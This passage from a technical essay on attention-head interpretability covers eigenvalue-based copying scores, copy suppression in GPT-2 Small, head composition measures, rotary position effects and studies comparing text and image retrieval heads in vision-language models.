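| none | (2, 0), (0, 1) | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| rotation by 45 degrees | (1.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1.5) | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| shear (adds the second coordinate to the first) | (2, −1), (0, 1) | 2, 1 | 2.29, 0.87 |

Most models rescale each vector to a standard length before a layer processes it. Unlike a shear, a rotation is compatible with this step, so singular values are more useful in practice than the last row suggests.

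The QK matrix keeps very little under an arbitrary change. Its symmetric part, which gives the same score when two positions swap their vectors, keeps only the number of its positive, negative and zero eigenvalues. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, counted these in 9,512 heads from fourteen language models. In every head, exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues were negative. O'Desky proved that the usual design of a head leads to this almost regardless of what the head has learned. Each channel multiplies a number q from the query by a number k from the key, and

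$$qk = \tfrac{1}{4}(q+k)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(q-k)^2$$

so each channel contributes one positive and one negative square. An earlier analysis of a GPT-2 head had found 33 negative values among the 64 largest and suggested that they made the head "self-suppressing". Since the overall split is always even, a count close to half is weak evidence of anything special about that head.

Matching singular values can also mislead, because two heads can share them and still attend differently. For example, suppose a text has two tokens with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two heads have QK matrices with the rows (3, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0), (0, 3). Both matrices have the singular values 3 and 0. At the second token, the first head scores both tokens zero and divides its attention evenly, while the second head puts 95% of its attention on the second token. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under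 Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) uses this kind of example to show that the singular values of the scores don't determine the attention. The two matrices differ only by a swap of axes, so the heads would attend identically if the token vectors were also swapped for the second head.

Eigenvalues and singular values describe a head in isolation, without showing how its directions line up with what the residual stream contains. If these values differ between two heads, the two can't be the same head in different coordinates. Matching values are much weaker evidence that the heads are the same, since a head that copies colours and a head that copies word endings could have identical eigenvalues.

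### The copying score

One property that eigenvalues do capture is whether a head tends to reinforce what it reads. The copying score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their sizes:

$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The score is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive and −1 if every eigenvalue is negative. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator, but their absolute values still add to the denominator. A matrix that rotates every vector by 90 degrees therefore scores 0. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) calls the score the fraction of positive eigenvalues. This is slightly wrong, because the score is 0.5 when three quarters of the eigenvalues are positive, the rest are negative, and all have the same absolute value.

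Elhage and colleagues apply the idea to the full circuit from input token to output token:

$$M = W_U\,W_{OV}\,W_E$$

Here $W_E$ turns tokens into stream vectors, and $W_U$ turns stream vectors into logits. Each entry of M is how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. The change of coordinates cancels out because $W_E$ becomes $B W_E$ and $W_U$ becomes $W_U B^{-1}$, so one can compare M entry by entry between two language models with the same vocabulary. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of 12 heads were clearly copying by this measure.

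With 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries. *ReDeEP* (2024) considers its eigenvalues to require too much computation for large models and uses the trace, the sum of the diagonal, instead. The trace equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so it has the same sign as the copying score, but it doesn't show how many eigenvalues are positive. For example, one eigenvalue of 10 and nine of −1 give a positive trace. The shortcut may also be unnecessary. Two matrices multiplied in either order have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so for a head with 64 dimensions they can be computed from $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which is only 64 by 64.

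A high score does not prove that a head copies. Suppose M has the rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4). Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so it gets the maximum score of 1. Yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Elhage and colleagues knew of such cases and treated positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying "on average".

### Same attention, opposite effect

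The score distinguishes heads that have the same attention pattern. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each coordinate of the final residual stream is the logit of the corresponding token. Two heads share a QK matrix with rows (0, 3) and (3, 0), so each token attends mostly to the other. When the model reads "a b", both heads at b assign attention scores of 3 to a and 0 to b, which puts 0.95 of the attention on a.

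The first head has the OV matrix from the table above, with 2 and 1 on the diagonal. It adds about 1.91 to the logit of a and 0.05 to the logit of b. If the model otherwise considered the two tokens equally likely, a now has a probability of 87%. The second head's OV matrix has −2 and −1 on the diagonal, and it lowers the probability of a to 13%. Their copying scores are

$$\frac{2+1}{2+1} = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{-2-1}{2+1} = -1$$

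The two OV matrices also have the same singular values, 2 and 1, because singular values are never negative. These heads would look identical in a comparison of attention patterns and singular values.

Language models contain heads of both kinds. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) examines head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", the early layers predict "love" again, and the head attends to "love" and suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. An induction head also attends to an earlier copy of the token that seems likely to come next, but it raises that token's logit. McDougall and colleagues classify the "anti-induction heads" that Olsson and colleagues had noticed earlier as suppressing heads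 of this kind.

Most of their evidence comes from the weights. They computed the token-to-output matrix, passing each token through the first MLP because that layer changes GPT-2's token vectors considerably. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, a token's own logit was among the ten that the head would lower most when attending to it. They also computed the QK circuit, with the predicted token on the query side. For 95.72% of tokens, the best-matching key was the same token. Results on real text were largely consistent with this. When the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

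*Tracing Facts or just Copies* (2025) also lists this head among those that support the factual answer when recall competes with copying from the context. A head that suppresses a copied wrong answer would have that effect without storing any facts. This head's OV matrix makes that explanation plausible, but someone who measured only its effect on the answer might call it a "fact head".

### Pixels in, classes out

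The token-to-output circuit depends on a language model reading and predicting the same kind of thing, but an ordinary ViT classifier reads image patches and predicts classes. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours, $W_E$ takes 768 numbers per patch. If the model distinguishes 1,000 classes, $W_U$ produces 1,000 logits. The product $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ then has 1,000 rows and 768 columns. Because it isn't square, it has no eigenvalues and therefore no copying score.

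The rectangular matrix has some use because each row describes a pattern of pixels that would raise the score of one class if the class token attended to a patch containing it. But the matrix covers only a direct path from a first-layer head to the output and ignores everything later layers do.

Some image models don't have this problem. Chameleon turns images into tokens and predicts tokens from the same fixed vocabulary, so M is square for images as well. Models trained to reconstruct hidden patches also have pixels as both input and output, although a separate decoder often complicates the path between them. The problem remains in VLMs such as Qwen3-VL-8B, because patches enter the backbone as continuous vectors and only text comes out. One can still check which words a head favours when it reads from an image position, as some studies of image retrieval heads do.

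One can also skip the tokens and compute the copying score of $W_{OV}$ itself, which is square in every transformer. A positive score means that the head adds information back in roughly the same direction it reads it from. Whether this makes any particular output more likely depends on the later layers.

The sign of a head's OV eigenvalues needs care in comparisons, because typical values seem to differ between text and image models. Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, multiplied the value and output matrices of whole layers and found that the product's diagonal tends to be clearly negative in pretrained ViTs. In language models the pattern was weaker and often had the opposite sign. This product is the sum of the heads' OV matrices, so a negative diagonal means that negative eigenvalues outweigh positive ones across the layer, though single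 heads may differ. The sign also appears to matter for training. A small ViT initialized to imitate these patterns reached 91.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.65% when the sign of the value-output product was reversed.

A ViT head with a score of −0.2 might therefore be ordinary for its model, while a text head with the same score could stand out. A negative score in the residual stream also doesn't have to mean the kind of suppression seen in GPT-2. Elhage and colleagues suggest that heads with large negative eigenvalues that mostly attend to their own position may be deleting information that is no longer needed.

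### How heads connect

Another way around the missing common coordinates is to compare how each head connects to the other heads in its own model. An earlier head can influence a later one through its queries, its keys or its values. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition and measure them from the weights. For K-composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, the score is

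$$\text{K-composition} = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\,W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert\;\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high if the later head's keys read from the directions in which the earlier head writes strongly. Calculating it doesn't require a vocabulary, so the method is the same for a ViT as for a language model.

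This allows a structural test for induction heads. In a two-layer language model, Elhage and colleagues found high K-composition between a previous-token head and the induction heads. The matrix that this connection adds to the QK circuit had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected if the head matches identical tokens. The OV circuit also had mostly positive eigenvalues. High K-composition does not guarantee either result. They later found a bug in the code behind their diagram of these connections. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but it also shows two of the induction heads reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

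The score works less well in larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tried it on pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier research had shown to interact, but these pairs didn't reliably score higher than random ones. They then split each matrix into 64 simple parts, one for each singular value, and scored the parts separately. One part of an "inhibition head", which keeps a later head from attending to a repeated name, scored five standard deviations above the average part. Removing the highest-scoring part of a single inhibition head usually weakened the inhibition by 7 to 14%.

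Unfortunately, the method found no such narrow channel for K-composition, the kind on which ordinary induction heads depend. A different measure does better there. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* ignores the strength of each direction and measures only the overlap between the subspace where one head writes and the subspace where another reads. If $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m$ are the angles between two subspaces of m dimensions, the overlap is

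$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i$$

which ranges from 0 to m. In a two-layer model, this was high for exactly two pairs, each made up of a previous-token head and the strongest induction head. The composition score picked out only one of the two. In GPT-2 Small the measures agree on most pairs, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but not on the pairs that matter. Among those in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations lie between −0.25 and 0.19.

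Both measures depend on lengths or angles, so rotating the space doesn't change them, but stretching it can. They also need a separate baseline for each model. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream have an expected overlap of 64²/768, or about 5.3. In a model with 128-dimensional heads and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, the expected overlap is 4.

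### Position changes the QK circuit

So far the QK circuit has been a single matrix, which is accurate only for some position encodings. If the model adds a position vector p to each token's vector x, the score in the first layer expands into four terms:

$$(x_i+p_i)^{T} W_{QK}\,(x_j+p_j) = x_i^{T}W_{QK}x_j + x_i^{T}W_{QK}p_j + p_i^{T}W_{QK}x_j + p_i^{T}W_{QK}p_j$$

The last term depends only on the two positions and is unaffected by changes of coordinates. For a ViT with 196 patches, it is a 196 by 196 table showing which patches the head scores higher from each position, regardless of the image. This gives a direct structural test for an offset head, but the test is less reliable in deeper layers, where earlier heads and MLPs have altered the position information.

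With rotary encoding, position enters through a rotation instead, and the score for a token at distance i − j is

$$s_{ij} = (W_K x_j)^{T} R^{\,i-j}\, W_Q x_i$$

where R is a rotation that the designers fix in advance. O'Desky describes this as a different bilinear form, in effect a different QK matrix, for each distance. Analysing only $W_Q^{T} W_K$, which corresponds to distance zero, can miss what makes a head a previous-token head.

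On images, a two-dimensional version rotates some channels according to the difference in rows and others according to the difference in columns:

$$s_{ij} = (W_K x_j)^{T} R_{\text{row}}^{\,\Delta r}\, R_{\text{col}}^{\,\Delta c}\, W_Q x_i$$

A sequence of 196 tokens without a causal mask has 391 possible distances, from −195 to 195. A grid of 14 by 14 patches has 27 × 27 = 729 possible offsets, each with its own QK matrix.

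The same learned weights can therefore produce different behaviour under the two schemes. Each pair of channels contributes a term to the attention score proportional to $\cos(\omega\Delta - \varphi)$, where ω is the fixed speed of rotation, Δ is the distance, and φ is an angle that depends on the head's weights and inputs. If φ = ω, the term is largest at a distance of 1. In text, the term then favours the previous token. If the two-dimensional scheme assigns the pair to rows, the term favours every patch in the row above, and other channels have to select the column. The same would happen to an inherited head's old matrices in a VLM that gives image tokens row and column positions.

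Rotary encoding also makes it easier to compare heads across models. The rotation speeds are the same in every model that uses the same scheme, so one can check whether two heads rely on fast or slow channels without matching their coordinates. The earlier test of local heads in a video generator and an image generator used this property.

### Describing CLIP heads in words

For vision models, researchers have found a partial substitute for a shared vocabulary. OpenAI's CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. If a head in the image encoder writes in a certain direction, one can therefore look for phrases whose vectors point the same way. Gandelsman and colleagues' TextSpan method does this with each head's outputs over a large set of images. They found heads that specialise in colours, numbers or geographic locations.

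Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to weights instead of outputs in *From Weights to Concepts*. They split each OV matrix into pairs of singular vectors, one for a direction the head reads and one for the direction it writes in response. They then described each direction as a combination of a few phrases that fit the direction and resemble each other. In the last four layers of a 24-layer CLIP model, the phrases for one head's strongest direction were "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and those for another's were "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". The method uses no images, so the choice of dataset can't distort the result, although the choice of phrases still can.

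Language models allow a similar reading, because $W_U$ converts a direction into tokens. *Tracing Facts or just Copies* applies this reading to GPT-2's heads. In principle, one could compare a text head and a CLIP head by the words that describe what they write. However, in *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026), the heads of an ordinary language model with 125 million parameters promoted incoherent tokens on the one prompt examined, while the MLPs promoted sensible ones. Two heads that both write "red" may also do so by different rules.

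These descriptions may be more useful for comparing a model with models derived from it. Gentile and colleagues report that fine-tuning CLIP mostly changes the strength of existing directions and adds few new ones. This fits the evidence that heads in a VLM often keep the roles they had in the language backbone, though CLIP is a different kind of model.

### Vision circuits without heads

Some circuit studies of ViTs deliberately leave out the attention heads. One example is *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which traces how an ordinary ViT, CLIP's image encoder and DINOv2 (a ViT that Meta trained without labels) classify images. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that break each residual stream vector into a few active "features", and links features in one layer to features in the next. People examined 6,600 of the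 features and found, among others, detectors for curves at particular angles and for particular places in the image.

The resulting circuits account for much of the models' behaviour. Faithfulness measures how much of the class score remains when only the circuit is active. Across circuits of different sizes, it averaged 94.1% for the ViT, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP, compared with 27 to 30% for random features.

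Kim and colleagues bypassed the attention modules and averaged each feature over all patches, because an image has hundreds of patches and a circuit diagram showing every movement of information between them would be too large to read. This is reasonable for explaining a classification, but it removes the positional information needed to compare heads. Without positions, a circuit can't show that information moved from one patch to another, so it can't contain an induction head even if the model does.

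### Is structure too strict a test?

Requiring heads of the same type to share QK and OV structure may be too strict, because different matrices can do the same job. GPT-2's induction heads appear to use position vectors, while those in other models match a token's predecessor, but both kinds continue a repeated sequence. One model may also split between two heads a job that another model does with one, in which case neither of the two would match the single head.

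Researchers can learn a lot without comparing matrices. Variengien and Winsor transferred a model's mid-layer state from one question to another. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the model then applied the transferred question to the new text, giving the correct answer at least 70% of its usual probability. They also used this separation between the question and the text to protect models against distracting instructions hidden in a text, which required a person to check only one input. This raised Pythia-12b's accuracy on such texts from 15.5% to 97.5%.

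Two heads that behave alike on the inputs tested may behave differently on others. A simplified calculation with the two induction mechanisms shows how. Suppose that a correct match receives an attention score of 6 and that 100 other tokens receive 0. If the current token occurred once before, both mechanisms put 0.80 of their attention on the token that followed it, so a test with a single repeat can't distinguish them. Now suppose the current token occurred twice before, with different tokens after it. A head that matches predecessors scores both of these tokens 6 and gives them 0.89 of its attention in total. In the position-based mechanism, an earlier head first averages the two positions, so each of the two tokens gets only half the score, and together they receive 0.29 of the attention. This calculation assumes that position vectors don't overlap and ignores the rescaling between layers.

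Copy suppression provides some evidence for the reply. McDougall and colleagues found that head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 Small improves predictions on ordinary web text by suppressing overconfident copying. Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found that the head favours wrong answers, which would suggest that the model does better without it. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression as they had read it from the weights, and 76.9% of its effect remained.

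This analysis still left about a quarter of the effect unexplained, and McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that their idealised inputs don't fully reflect what the head receives. To predict behaviour on new inputs from the weights, we also need some knowledge of what the stream will contain. The word "only" in the reply is therefore too strong, because a functional description that has survived varied tests can predict new cases too, as Variengien and Winsor's results suggest.

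I think the objection succeeds against requiring equal matrices, or even equal eigenvalues. It is less convincing against requiring the same rule, meaning that both heads select positions by the same relation, treat what they read in the same way, and get the information they need from the same kind of earlier head. By that standard, GPT-2's induction heads match those of other language models in their OV circuits but apparently not in their QK circuits. Reporting this is more informative than just calling them all induction heads.

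## Do text and image retrieval use the same heads?

The name "retrieval head" comes from research on long texts. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed a short statement, the needle, in a long unrelated text, the haystack, and asked the model a question that only the needle answers. As Li and colleagues describe the method, a retrieval head copies the answer from the needle token by token.

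Suppose the needle is "The beacon over the hill is a lighthouse" and the question asks what the beacon is. When the model writes "lighthouse", a head gets credit if the token it attends to most is "lighthouse" in the needle. A head that does this for three tokens of a four-token answer scores 0.75. Fewer than 5% of heads in language models account for this retrieval, and disabling them makes the model give fluent but wrong answers.

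This test measures a head's attention directly and its output indirectly. The model's next token is the one the head attends to, which suggests that the head supplied it, although another head could have done so.

If a photograph of a lighthouse replaces the needle, the right answer is still "lighthouse", but the photograph enters the language backbone as a few hundred patch vectors, none of which is that word. No head can copy a token that the input doesn't contain, so every head would score zero, even one that the model needs to find the photograph.

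Text inside an image is an intermediate case. A scanned invoice can contain the answer in print, so researchers can still check whether a head attends to the place where the next word appears. Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* and called the heads they found OCR heads, after optical character recognition. Their score works like the one for text retrieval heads and has the same limitation when the answer isn't written in the picture.

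### From copied words to evidence regions

Copying was already too narrow a test for text, because a model may have to infer an answer that the needle never states in those words. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the requirement. They measured how much attention goes from the question to the relevant passage, whatever the model then writes. Li and colleagues extended this score to images:

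$$S_h = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\,\sum_{j \in E} A^{h}_{ij}$$

Here q is the set of question tokens, and E is the set of tokens (words or image patches) that hold the evidence. Li and colleagues then replace the question with "N/A", compute the score again and subtract it from the original. A head that attends to the evidence regardless of the question therefore gets no credit.

Other studies used different scores. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues at the Korean institute KAIST compared several earlier scores before choosing their own. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues at Seoul National University used another score for the pointer heads.

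| Name of the heads | Evidence | Attention measured from | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval heads | text | answer tokens | the strongest attention falls on the token to be copied |
| Query-focused retrieval heads | text | question tokens | much attention on the relevant passage |
| OCR heads | text in an image | answer tokens | the strongest attention falls on the right place |
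| Multimodal retrieval heads (Li and colleagues) | text or an image | question tokens | more attention on the evidence than with an empty question |
| Visual retrieval heads (KAIST) | a region of an image | answer tokens | much attention on the region |
| Pointer heads (Seoul) | one of several images | the last word naming the object | the right image gets the most attention |

Most of these scores no longer measure what a head passes on when they are applied to images. A head can count as a retrieval head by attending to the right photograph, even if its output contains nothing that helps answer the question.

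### How many heads the two tasks share

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison of text and image retrieval. They tested six VLMs from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The haystacks mixed web text with images and were 8,000 to 128,000 tokens long. In the text task, the needle was a sentence. In the image task, it was a small picture inserted into one of the haystack's larger images, and the model had to choose the matching picture from several candidates. For each task, they selected the 5% of heads with the highest scores.

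On average, 51% of the top text heads were also top image heads, with a range of 18% to 64% across models and haystack lengths. Two random sets of this size would share 5%, so even the lowest overlap is well above chance. Measurement noise explains only a small part of the difference between the sets. When Li and colleagues measured Qwen3-VL-8B on separate small samples, the image sets shared 85% of their heads, and the text sets shared more.

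Li and colleagues also rendered the text needles as images. The top heads for this rendered text overlapped 79% with the top heads for ordinary text (range 50% to 92%). The team concludes that the content matters more than whether it arrives as text or image tokens.

That may be right, but the tasks also differ in other ways. Rendering the needle as an image leaves the question and answer unchanged, so the 79% isolates the effect of changing the input fairly well. The ordinary image task also changes the question, the form of the answer and the size of the target, so the 51% reflects a change of task as well as modality. A better comparison would ask "What colour is the kettle?" once with a sentence that gives the colour and once with a photograph that shows it.

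The high overlap that Li and colleagues found for rendered text also seems at odds with Baek and colleagues' paper on OCR heads, whose subtitle refers to the heads' "distinctive role". The two results may not conflict, because Baek and colleagues measured attention from the answer, while Li and colleagues measured it from the question.

Image retrieval heads also depend more on the haystack than text retrieval heads do. In the same six models, only 60% of the top image heads at 8,000 tokens were still top image heads at 128,000, compared with 71% of the text heads. Lengthening the haystack replaced 40% of the top image heads, while switching between the text and image tasks replaced 49%. When images rose from none to 40% of the haystack's items, an average of 72% of the top image heads and 87% of the top text heads stayed in the top set across three models. The measured overlap between a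 model's text heads and image heads therefore depends partly on the haystacks used to find them.

### What happens without these heads

To test whether Qwen3-VL-8B needs its image retrieval heads, Li and colleagues disabled the top 58 and compared the result with two random controls:

| Heads disabled | Accuracy on image retrieval |
|---|---|
| none | 55.0% |
| 58 random heads | 35.7% |
| 58 layer-matched random heads | 22.8% |
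| top 58 image retrieval heads | 0.0% |

The selected heads clearly matter more than the controls. But disabling the layer-matched random heads also removes 32 of the model's 55 points, so much of the damage comes from disabling any 58 heads in these layers.

The score of exactly zero is also odd, because guessing among the candidate pictures would sometimes be right. On other benchmarks, disabling retrieval heads made the model reject all the options or ask for more information, as if it had received no image. If it did the same here, it would score lower than a model that guessed, even though it had lost no more information.

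Li and colleagues got better evidence from a narrower intervention, which blocked only the 58 heads' attention to the needle from the question and answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 20.6% on text and from 55% to zero on images. The heads were otherwise intact, so general damage is a less likely explanation.

The heads also mattered outside the tasks used to find them. Li and colleagues combined the top heads from their four retrieval tasks (text, rendered text and two kinds of image search) and disabled them while the model answered questions about long documents and slides. Scores fell from 48.2% to 5.7% on the documents and from 71.2% to 8.9% on the slides. When they disabled random heads instead, the model still scored 32.2% and 52.6%.

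These experiments show that Qwen3-VL-8B needs its text heads for text retrieval and its image heads for image retrieval, but not whether it also needs its text heads for image retrieval. Testing that would require disabling the heads that only the text task selects and measuring image retrieval, then doing the reverse. Disabling the combined set can't separate the two roles either, because documents and slides contain both words and pictures.

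### Twenty heads that locate objects

The visual retrieval heads that Park, Choi and colleagues identified attend to a described object, such as "the man in the red shirt", while the model writes the coordinates of a box around it. They selected the heads using 200 examples. They counted an answer as correct if the overlap between the model's box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

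*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* reports in its abstract that disabling the top 20 heads lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points across eleven VLMs. The largest drop in its detailed results is slightly bigger, from 93.6% to 8.8% in InternVL3-8B. InternVL3.5-8B kept the most accuracy, but still fell from 90.5% to 32.1%. Disabling 20 random heads lowered accuracy by at most 8 points in any of the eleven models, although the random heads were not matched to the top heads by layer.

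The way the models failed supports the label. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, disabling the heads rarely affected the format of the answer. The model still wrote valid coordinates, but for the wrong place. General damage would probably have caused more formatting errors as well.

The same 20 heads do more than produce coordinates. Disabling them also lowered four models' accuracy on other visual questions by 9 to 41 points, across seven benchmarks that covered colours and other attributes, spatial relations, counting and mathematics with diagrams. Disabling random heads never lowered it by more than 5 points.

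Park, Choi and colleagues also disabled heads selected by the methods for finding text retrieval heads and OCR heads. In all four models tested, this impaired object location less than disabling the visual retrieval heads did. The result suggests that locating an object depends on heads that the copying test doesn't select. However, the comparison favored the visual retrieval heads, because the researchers selected them on the same benchmark they used for the test. They did not test whether disabling the visual retrieval heads impairs retrieval from a long text.

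### Pointing at an image and writing about it

All the experiments so far select heads by where they attend. Park, Yu and colleagues asked whether the same heads also pass on information about the image they attend to. They showed a model five or six photographs, separated by unrelated text, and asked it for the best caption for "the image above that contains zebra". Only one photograph contained a zebra, but all four captions mentioned one, so the model had to find the right photograph.

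Each head was measured at the last mention of "zebra". The best pointer head, head 10 of layer 21, gave the zebra photograph the most attention in 87% to 92% of trials in the four VLMs tested (chance was 18%). On a separate benchmark with ten photographs per question, it picked the right one 79% to 84% of the time, compared with 57% for CLIP.

To find *writer heads*, the researchers trained a small linear model to match each head's output at the same word to the correct photograph. The model had to pick that photograph from 1,200. It succeeded 47% to 60% of the time for the best heads and 8% to 10% for the median head, compared with less than 0.1% by chance.

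The top 100 pointer heads and the top 100 writer heads had only 35 to 47 heads in common. Chance would give about 9, or 12 to 16 given that both groups are concentrated in the middle layers. So pointing and writing are related, but a head's attention predicts its output poorly. Among heads that pointed to the right image in 30% to 40% of trials, the 90th-percentile writer score was four times the 10th-percentile score.

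To find out which heads the models use, Park, Yu and colleagues divided the heads into those in both top 100s, those that only point and those that only write. They disabled equal numbers from each group while the model read questions such as "In the image that contains a sofa, is there a bottle?" Disabling heads from both top 100s gave the largest and most consistent losses. The clearest figures come from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an additional model, which answered 76.1% of questions correctly when it had two images to choose from:

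| Group | Extra loss compared with random heads, 5 disabled | Extra loss, 30 disabled |
|---|---|---|
| point and write | 12.3 points | 21.3 points |
| only point | 1.1 points | 13.2 points |
| only write | 0.3 points | 1.7 points |

Guessing gives about 50% on these yes-or-no questions, so a loss of 21 points removes most of the model's ability to answer them.

What a head writes seems to matter in addition to where it attends. When 30 heads were disabled in Qwen3-VL-8B, those in both top 100s were slightly worse pointers on average than those that only point, with mean pointer ranks of 35 and 29. Yet disabling the heads that only point did little more damage than disabling random heads. The pattern did not always hold in InternVL3.5-8B, where disabling 25 or more heads that only point did at least as much damage as disabling heads in both top 100s when there were five or more images.

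The writer score also has a weakness, because a trained classifier can find information in a head's output that later layers never use. This may explain why disabling the heads that only write had so little effect. These heads do read from the right image, since their writer scores fell by about half when Park, Yu and colleagues removed the contribution of that image's tokens. But the model seems to get the information it uses from elsewhere.

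The Seoul and KAIST studies used quite different tasks but found many of the same heads. Of the 20 visual retrieval heads that Park, Choi and colleagues list for Qwen3-VL-8B, 11 are among the 35 that both point and write in the Seoul study. The expected overlap by chance is less than one head. This makes it more likely that "image retrieval head" refers to a real group of heads in the model, however those heads relate to text retrieval.

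### The same heads ranked on text and images

Park, Yu and colleagues also ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B on a text task. They hid a number in a long mixture of text and images, asked for the number and measured each head's attention to it when the model was about to answer. The model got all 291 questions right. Some of the heads ranked very differently on the two tasks:

| Head | Rank for images | Rank for text |
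|---|---|---|
| layer 21, head 10 | 1 | 118 |
| layer 21, head 8 | 2 | 67 |
| layer 21, head 11 | 3 | 66 |
| layer 23, head 4 | 20 | 10 |
| layer 29, head 9 | 137 | 1 |
| layer 29, head 11 | 221 | 2 |

No head was in the top 10 for both tasks. The researchers' labels, "image-specific" for the first three heads and "text-specific" for the last two, are too strong. The model has 1,152 heads, so a head unrelated to text retrieval would have an expected rank of about 577. Rank 118 is in the top 11%, and ranks 66 and 67 are just outside the cutoff of 58 that Li and colleagues used for the same model. These ranks are compatible with the two tasks relying on overlapping groups of heads, with different heads ranking highest for each task.

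Park, Yu and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive because the two tests were not matched. An image covers hundreds of tokens, while the hidden number covers only a few. The image score counts how often the right image gets the most attention, while the text score averages the amount of attention. The tasks also have different formats, and the researchers measured attention at the word "zebra" in one and just before the answer in the other.

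The last difference is probably the most important. With the same images and questions, only 60 of Qwen3-VL-8B's top 100 pointer heads stayed in the top 100 when the image task was measured at the end of the prompt instead of at the object's name.

It might also explain why the strongest text heads are in later layers. The top 10 text heads are in layers 23 to 32, while the image pointers cluster in layers 19 to 23. Gandikota and colleagues found a chain of binding, relay and gaze heads in the same model, and there too the heads that match a word to a panel come before most of those that read the answer at the end. The image ranking may therefore pick out an early step of retrieval, and the text ranking a late one.

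### Question tokens or answer tokens?

Two of the studies appear to contradict each other about which tokens to measure attention from. Park, Choi and colleagues found that attention from the answer identifies the heads that a model needs most. Kadir and Sonntag compared twelve ways of selecting visual heads and got the best results with attention from the question.

The KAIST team selected heads in both ways and disabled them while four models located objects. Lower accuracy means that the model needed the selected heads more:

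| Model | Accuracy with all heads | 20 disabled, chosen from answer / question | 50 disabled, chosen from answer / question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.1% | 7.5% / 7.7% | 6.6% / 9.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3% | 20.4% / 51.1% | 9.3% / 7.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6% | 8.8% / 15.8% | 8.3% / 13.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5% | 32.0% / 45.7% | 17.0% / 10.4% |

Disabling 20 heads chosen from the answer did more damage than disabling 20 chosen from the question in every model, although the difference in Qwen2.5-VL-7B was negligible. With 50 heads disabled, those chosen from the question did more damage in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Choosing heads from the question therefore seems to find many of the necessary heads in these two models too, but ranks some of them lower.

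Kadir and Sonntag mainly compared sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. For each selection method, they found one set on comics and one on photographs. In their grid test, the two best sets, selected from questions that named an object, accounted for about half of what the hidden picture contributed. The corresponding sets selected from the answer accounted for 25% and 34%. When the questions used for selection named a position, such as "the third panel", the sets selected from the answer did slightly better than those selected from the question, accounting for 32% and 37% compared with 27% and 31%.

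So the conflict is narrower than it first appears, but it remains for questions that name an object. The number of heads may explain part of it, since the KAIST team's advantage for answer tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B disappeared at 50 heads. The interventions also differ. The KAIST team removed each head's whole output, while Kadir and Sonntag only stopped the heads from reading the image.

The most likely explanation is that models need the image at different moments in the tests. To write a box, a model has to produce several coordinates and can look at the object again for each one, so heads that read the image while the model writes are essential. In a multiple-choice test, the model writes only one letter and can compare the picture with the options before it starts. This fits Kadir and Sonntag's finding that their best heads matter at the question and options, not at the final token. Each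 team's preferred score measures attention at the point where the model seems to need the image in that team's test.

If this is right, neither answer tokens nor question tokens are better in general for choosing heads. One could test this in Qwen3-VL-8B by disabling each set of heads separately on a box task and a multiple-choice task about the same pictures, using the same number of heads and the same intervention each time. Heads chosen from the answer should matter more for the box task, and heads chosen from the question should matter more for the multiple-choice task.

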